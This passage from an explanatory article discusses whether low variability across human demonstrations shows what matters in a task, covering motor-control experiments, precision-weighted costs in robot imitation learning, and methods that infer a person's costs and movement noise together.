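The mug's position clearly varies more in the direction that doesn't matter after 200 placements, but slightly less in that direction after five. By then the person's aim has barely drifted, and their corrections add some variation in the direction that matters, because they respond to random errors that would not have recurred anyway. Five demonstrations in a row is a realistic number, since Calinon, Guenter and Billard used five for their chess move.

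Collecting demonstrations on different days would help, since the aim would have more time to drift. A learner could also record the order of the demonstrations. If errors in one direction persist from one attempt to the next, the person probably isn't correcting them. Researchers measure this persistence with the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each value and the next, though estimating it reliably takes many more than five attempts.

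Drift also depends on what people can see of their own performance. In two experiments with 36 young adults each, Roth and colleagues asked people to stop inside a long rectangle. The goal stayed the same, but on some blocks of trials participants saw where their hand had stopped, and on others they got only a pleasant sound and a little money when they succeeded. Successive endpoints were more strongly correlated when participants got only the reward, both in the direction that mattered for the task and in the one that didn't.

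Health can also affect how much people drift. In a third experiment, 10 people with Parkinson's disease drifted less along the rectangle than 12 people of similar age when the only feedback was whether they had succeeded. A learner that took drift as a sign of indifference would infer different preferences for the two groups, although both had the same instructions.

### Corrections the task did not need

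Other experiments have found people correcting deviations that seem to have no effect on the task. In one, people held an object still between the thumb, index finger and middle finger. A person can squeeze harder with all three, or shift some of the force from the index finger to the middle finger, without moving the object. But if the thumb pushes harder than the two fingers opposite, the object moves.

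In *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) had 12 people hold such an object for 68 seconds at a time. Only 1 to 3% of the variance in finger forces was of the kind that would move the object. The minimal intervention principle predicts this, but they also looked at how the forces changed over time.

If nobody corrects a force, random changes accumulate and it wanders further over time. The typical size of the fluctuations over a period of length n is proportional to nᵅ. The exponent α is 0.5 for a pure random walk, below 0.5 if changes tend to reverse, which suggests correction, and above 0.5 if they tend to continue in the same direction. The approximate exponents were as follows.

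| Change in force | 1–50 milliseconds | 250–500 milliseconds | 3.5–7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fingers squeeze harder (object stays still) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Index and middle finger trade force (object stays still) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Thumb pushes against both fingers (object moves) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first column shows little about intent, because people can hardly react within 50 milliseconds. But within half a second they were correcting harmless trade-offs in force between the two fingers, and over several seconds they also corrected the overall squeeze. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas regard this as a counterexample to the minimal intervention principle. They propose a continuum from weak to strong control instead of a division into controlled and uncontrolled variables.

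The evidence about the overall squeeze is weaker than it looks. On half the trials, participants had to keep the total force shown on a screen constant, so controlling the squeeze was part of the task. This strengthened the slow corrections of the squeeze but had no significant effect on the trades between fingers, which are therefore the better counterexample. "Harmless" also means only that the object stays still. A grip that is too loose will eventually drop the object, and one that is too tight tires the hand, so an optimal controller would not ignore the squeeze entirely.

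In this task, a learner can sensibly rank the forces' importance by how much they vary, because they vary least where the object would move. A test for whether the person makes any corrections at all would mark every force as important.

In *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick*, Kobayashi and Nozaki (2024) found that people corrected a harmless deviation even when doing so made them worse at the task. Participants held a virtual stick in both hands and moved its right tip to a target 10 centimetres away. The stick's tilt didn't matter as long as the tip reached the target. For 20 of the participants, none of whom noticed, the display then began to tilt the stick by up to 6 degrees during each movement. The stick pivoted around its right tip, so the tip's position was unaffected.

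People tilted the stick partway back even though its tilt did not affect the goal, and this sent the tip slightly off course. The effect was still there in the last 30 trials. Kobayashi and Nozaki suggest that people correct a mismatch between how the stick looks and how they expect it to look, whether or not the mismatch matters for the task.

People did not correct every oddity, though. In another of the experiments, the display rotated the path of the tip by 30 degrees. The 32 participants learned to compensate, which left the stick at an unusual angle on the screen, and they mostly did not correct that angle. Kobayashi and Nozaki note that this fits the minimal intervention principle. Another possible defense of the principle is that both experiments measured how people adapted to a tool that had begun to behave strangely, while the theory describes the control of tools whose behavior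 is already known.

Before any of these changes, all 72 participants had tilted the stick in much the same way, clockwise for targets on one side and anticlockwise for targets on the other, though nobody had asked them to. The tilt probably just reduced how far their hands had to travel. A robot watching them could easily mistake this precise, repeatable relation between the target and the stick's angle for part of the goal.

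### How practice removes the pattern

People's movements may reveal less about what matters in a task once they know it well, even though that would seem to make them the best demonstrators. Osu and colleagues had 17 people practise moving a hand through a series of targets within a time limit. Each person continued until they had succeeded 50 times, which took an average of 106 attempts in the easiest version of the task and 345 in the hardest.

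At first, the paths varied more between the targets than at them, as Todorov and Jordan had found. With practice, the paths varied less between the targets, where the task imposed no constraint, and about as much as before at the targets. This difference in variation shrank significantly in five of the six versions. By the end, only two versions still had places between targets where the paths varied significantly more than at the targets on either side.

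The remaining variation was more closely related to speed. Osu and colleagues compared the hand's position at the same stage of each movement and found that it generally varied more when the hand was moving fast. In some versions of the task, the hand slowed down midway between two targets, and its position varied least there rather than at the targets. A learner that used precision to measure importance would then give the most weight to this midpoint, even though the person was not aiming for it.

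Osu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that practised people follow a planned path. On this view, some of the early variation came from searching for a good path, and it disappeared once people had found one. They acknowledge that optimal feedback control might also explain the change, if practised people give more weight to effort and so converge on the least tiring route. Both explanations are a problem for a robot that learns from experts, because someone who has carried mugs across the same room many times may take the same route every time, even if many other routes would do just as well.

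People's response to a disturbance may still show what matters. To check whether practice had changed their results, De Comite and colleagues analysed only the last 12 trials in each condition where the target narrowed gradually. By then participants had made hundreds of reaches, and how strongly their muscles responded to the push still depended on what the target was doing. The task was too different from Osu and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people can settle into a fixed path and still be able to correct selectively.

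### Trying things out after a failure

Beginners, by contrast, vary their movements on purpose, or at least in response to failure. van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and Cashaback (2023), in *Failure induces task-irrelevant exploration during a stencil task*, studied this with a pen and a drawing tablet. Participants rubbed at a small circle on the screen as if erasing it, and it turned green if they had pressed with roughly the right force. The pattern of their strokes had no effect. The analysis covered 21 people, who each did up to five sessions at home.

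People changed the force more after a failure than after a success, as they would if they were searching for the right force. They also changed the pattern of their strokes more after a failure, and kept doing so throughout the five sessions. They may have believed that the pattern affected success, as it would when rubbing out a real stain. Van der Kooij and colleagues mention this as a limitation of the study.

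The extra variation in the strokes would not mislead a learner, because the strokes were irrelevant. The variation in force is more serious, because force was the only thing that mattered and participants varied it while learning. They needed about 78 attempts on average to master each new force. Roth and colleagues likewise found that people changed their reaches more after a miss, in both the relevant and irrelevant directions.

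A robot could partly deal with this by recording which attempts succeeded and ignoring the early ones. But if it waits too long, practice may have removed the pattern it is looking for. The most informative demonstrators might be people who have learned what matters but haven't yet settled into a routine, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Spread without any corrections

Even when people do vary more in harmless directions, selective correction need not be the cause. The simulated arm in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (Berret and Jean, 2020) produced the same pattern when it pointed at a line, just by stiffening itself in advance. Joints have muscles that pull in opposite directions, and tensing both at once is known as *co-contraction*. In the simplest version of the model, two muscles with activations u₁ and u₂ produce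 a turning force on the forearm of

T(u₁ − u₂) − K(u₁ + u₂)θ,

where θ is the angle of the forearm from its resting position, and T and K are constants. If both activations are equal, the first term is zero and the muscles don't push the arm in a new direction. The second term pulls the arm back whenever something displaces it, and it pulls harder the more tense the muscles are. The arm acts like a spring, so the brain doesn't have to detect the displacement or send a new command.

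The model sets all the muscle activations before the movement starts. It balances effort against accuracy, because tensing opposing muscles is tiring. In one simulation, the hand had to reach forwards while a force pushed it away from the straight path. When only effort and smoothness counted, the final sideways position had a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy reduced this to 0.9 centimetres but took about 30 times the effort.

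Stiffening the arm is therefore worthwhile only when accuracy matters. In the line-pointing task, only errors across the line were penalized, so preventing spread along it had no benefit. Berret and Jean call this a "no intervention principle" because the controller never responds to an error.

Stiffening the arm would not mislead a robot if people did it only in the directions that matter, but muscles may not allow that. In the simulation with the sideways force, the arm also became stiffer in the direction of the reach, because the six simulated muscles could not stiffen it in one direction alone. The hand would then be more precise in a direction where the person didn't need precision. In similar experiments, real people adjusted their stiffness more selectively than the simulated arm did, so this may be less of a problem with human demonstrators.

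Stiffness that people set in advance also cannot explain all the experiments. Participants in the study by De Comite and colleagues didn't know whether the target would narrow until they had started moving. In the vibration experiment, the channel guided the hand and the vibration did not displace it, so stiff muscles had nothing to resist. The vibration could have triggered a spinal reflex, which is stronger in tense muscles, but such reflexes take less than 40 milliseconds, and the difference in responses between the targets took about 100 milliseconds to appear.

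Berret and Jean propose a more direct test with people who have lost the sense of position in their arms. The participants would see the arm and the target before each movement, but not the arm while it moved. If their endpoints still spread out along a line, they could not be correcting errors during the movement.

### A preference with other influences

Defenders of the minimal intervention principle can accept most of these results if the principle describes a tendency and not a strict rule. They have a good explanation, which Keyser and colleagues credit to Nashed and colleagues, for the corrections people make when moving towards wide targets. The person has to stop at the target, so they must cancel any sideways speed even if their sideways position doesn't matter, and doing so early takes less effort. An optimal controller would therefore make some correction, but a weaker one than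 for a narrow target.

Keyser and colleagues suggest checking this by asking people to swing through the target without stopping. The corrections should become smaller if people had been making them only in order to stop, and stay the same if automatic reflexes were responsible.

According to Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, supporters of the uncontrolled manifold approach also concede that people may control some variables preferentially without completely ignoring the others. In a study of walking, Dingwell and colleagues found corrections in both relevant and irrelevant directions, but still concluded that the nervous system largely "ignores non-essential variations".

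This makes the principle more plausible but less useful to a robot. If the rule were strict, a single clear correction would prove that a feature mattered. Under the weaker version, people correct important deviations more strongly when other factors are equal, which they seldom are in ordinary demonstrations. People may also correct a deviation because it looks odd, or leave it because they haven't seen it.

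Disturbing the person's movement removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose one person has shaky hands, with random errors of variance 4 at every step, and corrects half of any deviation at the next step. Another has steady hands, with errors of variance 1, and corrects only a fifth. The variance of position settles at 5.3 for the shaky person and 2.8 for the steady one, so the steady person seems to care more. If someone knocks both 3 centimetres off course, however, the shaky person moves back by an average of 1.5 centimetres at the next step and the steady one by only 0.6.

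A robot could look for accidents of this kind, such as a bumped elbow, or it could gently nudge the person's arm. Either method would also help when a feature has stayed constant only because nothing disturbed it. But one nudge would not show what the person wants. In the vibration experiment, people made almost two-thirds of the usual correction even when their sideways position hardly mattered. A robot could recognise that as a weak response only if it had also seen how the same person reacted when the position did matter.

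## Using low variance across demonstrations as a sign of importance

A robot usually has to learn from a few recordings, without nudging the demonstrator. The easiest thing to measure in these recordings is how much each feature varies between demonstrations. In the mid-2000s, Sylvain Calinon, Aude Billard and colleagues in Lausanne turned this measurement into a cost function that penalizes an error more heavily if the feature varied little at that moment. Roboticists still use the idea, although its early successes depended partly on teachers who knew how to give demonstrations that suited the method.

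### From recordings to weights

Calinon and colleagues worked with a small humanoid robot. The teacher stood behind it and moved its arms through a task, and the robot recorded its joint angles, the positions of its hands in the room, their positions relative to an object, and whether each hand was open. A program compressed these recordings into fewer dimensions and aligned them in time.

Alignment matters because people don't move at the same pace every time. If a person passes the laptop after two seconds on one trip and three on the next, a second-by-second comparison mixes the passing with the approach, and the mug seems to vary more than it did. *Dynamic time warping* pairs each moment in one recording with a moment in the other. It computes the lowest cost of matching the first i moments of one with the first j moments of the other:

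γ(i, j) = h(i, j) + min{γ(i−1, j−1), γ(i−1, j), γ(i, j−1)},

where h(i, j) is the distance between the two positions. The pairing can wait in one recording while the other moves on, but it can't go backwards.

Aligning the recordings removes differences in timing, so the later steps cannot detect whether the teacher cared about speed. Because the alignment looks for the closest match in position, it can also make the paths seem more alike than they were. Leaving the recordings unaligned can be worse. The survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) warns that poor alignment or unequal lengths skew the distribution in a related method, probabilistic movement primitives.

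The program then fits a *Gaussian mixture*. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and in two or more dimensions it describes an oval cloud of points with a centre and a covariance. Several overlapping clouds can describe a long, curved band of points, with each cloud covering one stretch of the movement. Time is one of the dimensions. Calinon and colleagues tried up to ten clouds, penalised each extra one, and ended up with four to seven for each set of movements.

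*Gaussian mixture regression* uses the clouds to calculate a mean and a covariance for every moment. For a single cloud and a single position x, the formulas are

mean at time t = μₓ + (σₓₜ/σₜₜ)(t − μₜ)

variance = σₓₓ − σₓₜ²/σₜₜ,

where μₓ and μₜ are the cloud's centre, σₓₓ and σₜₜ are the variances of position and time, and σₓₜ is their covariance. Suppose a cloud is centred on step 50 and 30 centimetres, with a variance of 100 in time, a variance of 5 in position and a covariance of 20. The mean position rises by 0.2 centimetres per step, so at step 60 it is 32 centimetres. The variance of 5 includes this steady movement. Subtracting 20²/100 = 4 leaves a variance of 1, which is roughly how much the demonstrations differed at the same moment.

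Where clouds overlap, the program weights each cloud's result by how likely that cloud is to account for that moment. This gives a smooth path from only a few demonstrations, whereas averaging the recordings step by step would give a jerky one. But the variance stays constant within a cloud, so if precision matters only for an instant, the mixture can merge that instant into a longer stretch with higher variance.

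The last step turns the covariances into a cost:

H = (θ − θ̂)ᵀW₁(θ − θ̂) + (x − x̂)ᵀW₂(x − x̂) + (y − ŷ)ᵀW₃(y − ŷ).

Here θ contains the joint angles, x the positions of the hands in the room, and y their positions relative to the object. The hats mark the means from the regression, and each W is the precision (the inverse of the covariance) at that moment. If somebody has moved the object, the robot can't match all three means at once, so it chooses the arm movement with the lowest H.

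In one experiment, the teacher demonstrated seven times how to pick up a bucket with both hands and bring it to a particular place. The hands' positions relative to the bucket varied little between steps 30 and 50 of 100, when the hands grasped it. Their positions in the room varied little at the end. The robot then did the task with the bucket in new places, and Calinon and colleagues report that it adapted correctly to small changes. They don't count successes and failures, so this is evidence that the method can work but doesn't show how reliable it is.

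The teacher was also an expert. Calinon and colleagues explain that an expert tries to show as much of the variation a task allows as possible, while a naive user may do the task the same way every time. When a teacher deliberately varies everything that doesn't matter, low variance is a good sign of importance, whether or not people follow the minimal intervention principle.

### Five passes with a mug

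Suppose a person carries a mug past a laptop five times.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 30 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Height above table (cm) | 10 | 18 | 25 | 14 | 33 | 83.5 | 0.012 |

If the program ignores the slight correlation between the two features, each feature's weight is one divided by its variance. Distance gets 167 times the weight of height, so an error of 1 centimetre in distance adds the same penalty as an error of 13 centimetres in height.

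There is a case in which this rule is exact. Suppose a noisily rational person chooses the mug's position x with a probability proportional to

exp(−½(x − m)ᵀQ(x − m)),

where m is the ideal position and the matrix Q contains the true weights. With one feature of weight q, this is a bell curve with variance 1/q. With several features, we can rotate the axes until Q has no cross terms, and the expression then splits into a separate bell curve for each axis, again with variance 1/q. Rotating the axes back gives a covariance of Q⁻¹. The inverse of the covariance is therefore Q, and enough demonstrations would reveal it.

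Real demonstrations depart from this case in several ways. In the noisily rational model, a person who chooses less carefully has a lower β, and the covariance of their choices is (βQ)⁻¹. A lower β would not change the ratio of 167, but the weights at two different moments are comparable only if the person was equally careful at both. The precision also includes effort. If the person puts a weight q on being at the ideal position and a weight r on staying where the hand already is, the precision is q + r, so a robot that uses this precision and adds its own penalty on effort counts effort twice. People also have to move the mug to the position they choose, and their movements are noisy, so separating what they want from that noise requires a model of both.

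The rule also treats the average position as ideal and deviations in either direction as equally bad. In the example, it penalises passing 40 centimetres from the laptop as much as passing 20 centimetres away. Someone worried about spilling coffee on the keyboard would mind only the closer pass.

The weights can also be misleading because they depend on the units. If the mug's tilt had a standard deviation of 2 degrees, its variance would be 4 and its weight 0.25, an eighth of the weight on distance. In radians, the same tilt would have a weight of about 820, or 410 times the weight on distance. The robot would behave the same way in both cases, because switching to radians shrinks the squared error by the same factor as it increases the weight. The quantity (x − m)ᵀW(x − m) is a squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures deviations in standard deviations and has no units.

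But this means that an error of one standard deviation in tilt always gets the same penalty as one in distance, even if the first is harmless and the second ruins a laptop. We can use the weights to rank distance above height because both are in centimetres. To compare tilt with distance, we need to know how many centimetres of error are as bad as one degree, and the variances don't contain that information.

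### Moving the laptop

If the laptop stayed in the same place for all five passes, the recordings don't even show that it mattered. Suppose it was 10 centimetres from the edge of the table and the mug always passed on the far side of it, at 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 centimetres from the edge. The variance is again 0.5, so a program would give the edge the same weight as the laptop.

The remedy is to record positions in several *reference frames*, measuring them from several objects, and to move those objects between demonstrations. Suppose somebody moves the laptop before every pass, and the demonstrator still keeps the same distances from it.

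| Pass | Laptop from edge (cm) | Mug from laptop (cm) | Mug from edge (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 56 |
| 3 | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Variance | 62.5 | 0.5 | 73 |

The laptop now gets 146 times as much weight as the edge. If the person had been following the edge, the mug would have stayed a constant distance from the edge while its distance from the laptop varied.

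In *A Probabilistic Programming by Demonstration Framework Handling Constraints*, Calinon and Billard used this approach to teach a robot arm to take a glass from a shelf and put it on a coaster. They gave five demonstrations and varied the positions of both objects. The paths relative to the glass agreed closely from about step 200 to step 500 of 1,000, as the hand reached for it, and the paths relative to the coaster agreed closely at the end. The robot first followed the glass and then switched smoothly to the coaster, although nobody had programmed when to switch.

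At each moment, the robot combined the targets from the two frames in proportion to their precision. If the targets are x₁ and x₂ and their precisions are P₁ and P₂, the combined target is

(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹(P₁x₁ + P₂x₂).

For example, if the glass frame gives a target of 10 centimetres with a variance of 1, and the coaster frame gives 40 centimetres with a variance of 9, the robot aims for 13 centimetres. Calinon and Billard, in *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints*, show that multiplying the bell curves and minimising a precision-weighted cost both give this answer. The combined variance is 0.9, which is smaller than either original variance and would be the same if the two targets were identical instead of 30 centimetres apart.

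Reference frames only help with objects that somebody has included. In the bucket experiment, the programmers built in the positions relative to the object. If a notebook always moves with the laptop, the recordings can't separate those two either.

### Stiff in one direction and yielding in another

A robot also has to decide how hard to correct an error when something pushes it off course. Engineers often use a *linear-quadratic regulator* for this, which is the controller that minimises

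Σₜ (x̂ₜ − xₜ)ᵀQₜ(x̂ₜ − xₜ) + uₜᵀRuₜ.

The first part penalises deviations from the learned path x̂ₜ, and the second penalises large commands uₜ. Setting Qₜ to the precision (the inverse covariance) makes the robot stiff where people were consistent and yielding where they weren't. *Geometry-aware Manipulability Learning, Tracking and Transfer* (2018) describes making correction strength proportional to the inverse covariance as the typical choice in learning from demonstration. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) state in *Logic Learning from Demonstrations for Multi-step Manipulation Tasks in Dynamic Environments* that the purpose is to have the robot reproduce the variations in the demonstrations. With only one demonstration, there is no covariance to invert, so the programmer has to choose Qₜ.

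A controller that looks one step ahead and tracks a single feature corrects a fraction Q/(Q + R) of any error in that feature. With the weights from the five passes and R set to 1, the fraction is two-thirds for distance from the laptop and about 1% for height. If someone bumps the robot 9 centimetres towards the laptop and 9 centimetres up, it moves 6 centimetres back from the laptop but lowers the mug by only about a millimetre.

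Calinon, D’halluin and colleagues note in *Learning and reproduction of gestures by imitation* that where the demonstrations vary in position, tracking position loosely also lets a controller prioritize something else, such as matching the demonstrated speed.

People correct some errors early to avoid their later consequences, so low variance early in a movement already reflects later costs. If the robot uses the resulting precision as the immediate cost, and its controller adds up all future costs as usual, it counts the later costs twice and may track the early part of the movement more tightly than the person did.

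Precision-weighted control is useful for picking apples, which can swing on the branch. A picking arm should follow the swing closely just before it grasps the apple, but following it from far away wastes movement. In *DualLQR*, van de Ven, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm 40 demonstrations with a stationary cube as the target. One controller used a reference frame fixed to the arm's starting position, another used a frame attached to the target, and the robot averaged their commands, weighted by precision. Relative to the target, the demonstrations varied less towards the end, so the robot increasingly followed the fruit as the arm approached it.

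In simulation, the arm travelled 26% less on average than with a controller that used only the fruit's frame, and it was 7% more accurate in the final approach. The real arm grasped a fake apple on a pendulum in 109 out of 110 attempts. This is a strong result, though the task was easier because a motion-capture system tracked the apple and the suction cup tolerated about a centimetre of misalignment.

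Even with the precision, van de Ven and colleagues still had to tune R, which sets how much the robot avoids large commands. With a high R, the side of the suction cup hit the apple, which caused the one failure. With a very low R, the arm could knock the apple away and follow it. Grasps were fastest with values of R between these extremes.

Low variance did not always show what the demonstrator wanted here, either. In the starting frame, every path begins at zero by definition, so the demonstrations cannot vary there. This does no harm when picking apples, because the robot should start where it is. But a program that ranked parts of the task by low variance would put the starting position near the top.

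### Two routes and their average

Averaging causes a different kind of error when people have more than one way of doing a task. Suppose the mug passes 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop on five of ten trips and 20 centimetres to the right on the other five, with a variance of 1 around each route. The average path goes straight over the laptop. The overall variance is 1 + 20² = 401, so a robot that weights the path by inverse variance would follow it, but only loosely.

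Some versions of Gaussian mixture regression do worse. If the mixture has one cloud for each route, Calinon and colleagues calculate the combined variance as

h₁²V₁ + h₂²V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two clouds, and h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities that each cloud accounts for the present moment. With both probabilities at one half, this gives 0.5. The formula leaves out the distance between the clouds' centres, which contributes the other 400. The robot would therefore steer over the laptop with 800 times the weight that the full variance implies, and more firmly than it would follow either of the real routes.

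Squaring the probabilities also causes a smaller error when there is only one route. Halfway between two successive clouds, each has a probability of one half, so if their variances are equal, the formula halves the variance and doubles the weight, even if nothing in the demonstrations changes at that point. Van de Ven and colleagues use h instead of h², which removes this second error but still omits the distance between the centres.

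The roboticists in Lausanne had ways around the problem. In a task where the robot picked up a piece of sugar, Calinon and colleagues trained one model on four left-handed demonstrations and another on four right-handed ones. The robot computed the cost H for both and used the hand with the lower cost, so it switched hands at the midline of its body. Calinon, D'halluin and colleagues later put two table-tennis strokes, a drive and a topspin, into a single model. Their program used the movement's position and the clouds it had already passed through to estimate which cloud it had reached, so the robot could identify the stroke while making it.

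The first solution requires someone to sort the demonstrations by strategy. This is easy when the strategies use different hands, but harder when the differences are less obvious or people switch strategies partway through.

### Variability and uncertainty

The variance in a robot's model can be large because people did different things in the same situation (*variability*) or because the robot has too little data about that situation (*uncertainty*). Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026) uses those terms.

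*Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2019) explains that common methods capture either the variability across demonstrations or the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, but not both. Gaussian mixture regression measures variability. Far from any demonstration, it uses the covariance of the nearest Gaussian component, so the robot may follow a movement very stiffly even though nobody has demonstrated it. In Gaussian process regression, the variance grows with distance from the data, but the standard version assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, so it can't show where the teacher was careful.

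*Kernelized movement primitives* represent both. They begin with the means and covariances from a method such as Gaussian mixture regression, and compare the present situation with the demonstrated ones. If there is only one demonstrated situation, with variance V, the predicted variance simplifies to

(1/λ)(1 − k²/(1 + λV)).

The number k measures how similar the present situation is to the demonstrated one. It is 1 when they are the same and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The programmer chooses λ. When k is 1, the formula becomes V/(1 + λV), which is close to V if λV is small. When k is 0, it becomes 1/λ, whatever V is.

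With λ = 0.001, the two variances in the mug example become 0.5 and 77 near the demonstrations, and both become 1,000 far from them. A robot that uses the inverses of these variances as its weights will hold its distance from the laptop firmly and let its height vary near the demonstrations, but yield in every direction far from them.

Silvério and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that helped a person paint a board. They gave the robot seven demonstrations of taking a paint roller from the person and five of the painting strokes. The position of the person's hand determined where the robot's hand should go. The arm stiffened as it approached the handover point, where the demonstrations agreed, and again during the strokes. When the person's hand was between the two subtasks, the models of both subtasks had high variance and the arm was easy to push.

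It is sensible for the robot to yield both where demonstrations varied, which saves effort, and where it lacks data, which makes it safer. The difference matters more when the robot is working out what somebody wants. If the mug's height varied widely across demonstrations, the person may not care how high it is, but if the robot has never seen anyone carry a mug near a sleeping cat, it should probably ask. Silvério and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives a single covariance for both kinds of variance. They suggest choosing the settings so that uncertainty produces a much larger variance than people's movements physically could.

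This uncertainty accounts for unfamiliar situations, though, but not for having few demonstrations. The ratio of 167 came from only five passes. If the passes were independent and both features were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 17 to about 1,600. Kernelized movement primitives ignore this sampling uncertainty. Their formula includes the number of reference points, but the programmer chooses that number when sampling from the fitted mixture, so five passes and fifty passes with the same variance would give the same weights.

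The problem is worst when demonstrations agree by chance. If all five passes had been exactly 30 centimetres from the laptop, the variance would be zero and the weight infinite. Programmers can prevent this by adding a small constant to every variance, but that constant then determines how important the most consistent features seem.

### Guiding hands and speeding up robots

Precision can also set how firmly a machine guides a person. A *virtual fixture* is a force that pushes an operator's hand towards a path. *MOMO* (2026) derives its fixtures from demonstrations aligned by dynamic time warping and described with a Gaussian mixture, much as in the early work in Lausanne. These fixtures guide a person teaching a robot to grasp a ring and place it on a measuring station.

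Repeated demonstrations are harder to get in surgery because nobody can make the same cut twice. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations*, Mühlbauer, Piacentino and colleagues (2026) had operators move the instrument of a da Vinci research robot to a few points along the intended cut. A program gave these points a preset covariance and calculated a smooth path through them. The covariance grew between the points, and the guidance was about half as stiff there as at the points. The guidance began to fade at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 and disappeared at 4, so operators could leave the path if they wanted to do something else.

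Ten people, eight of them medical students, cut artificial tissue with and without the guidance. With it, the average error in the length of the cut fell from 1.1 to 0.7 millimetres. The largest sideways error fell from 1.1 to 0.9 millimetres, but this could have been chance, and time and workload did not improve significantly. The system uses precision to control stiffness, but it relies on the operator to mark the points that matter rather than inferring importance from variation.

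Newer methods use the consistency of demonstrations to decide where a robot can move faster. People often demonstrate slowly, and a robot could do the easy parts of a task more quickly. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate the demonstrations, then samples many actions from it at each recorded moment and estimates their *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they are. For a bell curve, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), so it increases with the variance σ². The method treats low entropy as a sign that the task needs precision, and speeds the robot up less there.

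Two later papers found that this makes robots too cautious in repetitive movements. *VOLT* (2026) attributes the problem to objects that always have the same goal position, which probably lowers the entropy whether or not the movement is delicate. In *ESPADA* (2025), the entropy method marked much of a repetitive scooping motion as precise. It also wrongly treated a brief phase with varied actions as unimportant, and the robot lowered its arm too early. ESPADA uses the meaning of each step instead, and in one kitchenware task it succeeded 16 times out of 20, compared with once out of 20 for DemoSpeedup. Both papers were promoting a competing method, but the failures are what one would expect if people can be consistent without being careful.

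*TSD* (2026) also uses low variance, but adds slow movement as a second sign of precision, since people tend to slow down for delicate work. It looks for moments when the robot's hand is moving slowly and its positions are close together across demonstrations. It compares each moment with those around it, so it can still find the precise parts when the objects are in different places each time. However, the two signs are not independent, because slow movements are less noisy. A hand that slows down only to turn a corner may look precise by both measures.

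## Inferring costs and noise together from recorded movements

A robot that weights features by their precision may treat a feature as important to a person only because the person has a steady hand. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer a person's costs and movement noise together. Most of their methods use how deviations develop during a movement as well as how large they are.

### Two people with the same spread

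Suppose two people each carry a mug past a laptop, and x(t) is the mug's distance from its ideal position at step t, in centimetres. At each step, the person corrects a fraction k of the deviation, and a new random error arrives:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) + noise.

If the noise has variance N, the variance of the deviation settles at N/(1 − (1 − k)²). As in the earlier example, the person with shaky hands corrects half of every deviation and the person with steady hands corrects only a fifth, but their noise now differs less.

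How much of a deviation people correct depends on both how much they care about it and how much effort correcting it takes. Suppose each person chooses the correction u that minimises qx² + ru², where x is the deviation left after the correction, q is its importance and r is the weight on effort. The best fraction to correct is then k = q/(q + r), so q/r = k/(1 − k).

| | Shaky person | Steady person |
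|---|---|---|
| Fraction corrected at each step (k) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Importance relative to effort (q/r) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between successive deviations | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both people's deviations have a variance of 1, so a precision rule would give them the same weight. But the shaky person cares four times as much relative to effort. We can see this difference in the order of the deviations, because the steady person's errors last longer. With 100 successive steps, the estimated correlation would typically be off by less than 0.1, so one long recording could be enough to tell 0.5 from 0.8.

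Even a perfect estimate of k gives only the ratio q/r. If a person cared ten times as much about the mug and also minded effort ten times as much, they would move exactly the same way.

Measurement error can spoil this simple method. If the camera adds an independent error with a variance of 0.6 to each recorded position of the steady person, the correlation between successive deviations falls from 0.8 to 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. The steady person now seems to correct as firmly as the shaky one. The difference shows up only over longer gaps, such as two steps, where the steady person's recorded deviations have a correlation of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for someone who really corrects half of every deviation. A reliable method therefore has to use the whole recording and model the camera's error.

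### Working out what the person believed

People also see their own movements imperfectly, so they correct the deviation they believe there is, which may not be the real one. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, take this into account. They start from Todorov's version of optimal feedback control, in which noise grows with the size of the command. In their model, the state x of the body and the person's observation y follow

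xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + movement noise

yₜ = Hxₜ + sensory noise.

The movement noise can grow with the command u, and the sensory noise can grow with the quantity the person perceives, as Weber's law describes for human perception. From noisy sensory observations, the person forms an estimate x̃ of the state and sends the command u = −Lx̃, where L is the feedback gain. Another gain, K, sets how far each new observation shifts the estimate. The best values of L and K depend on each other, so a program computes them in turn until they stop changing.

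That is the person's problem. The researcher has a different one, because a recording shows the movement but not the person's observations, estimates or commands. For any guess θ at the cost weights, the researcher wants to know how probable the recorded movement would be:

p(x₁, …, x_T | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | x₁, θ) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ) × …

Each factor depends on the entire movement so far, since all of it is evidence about what the person believed. The algorithm summarises this evidence as a bell curve over the possible values of the person's estimate.

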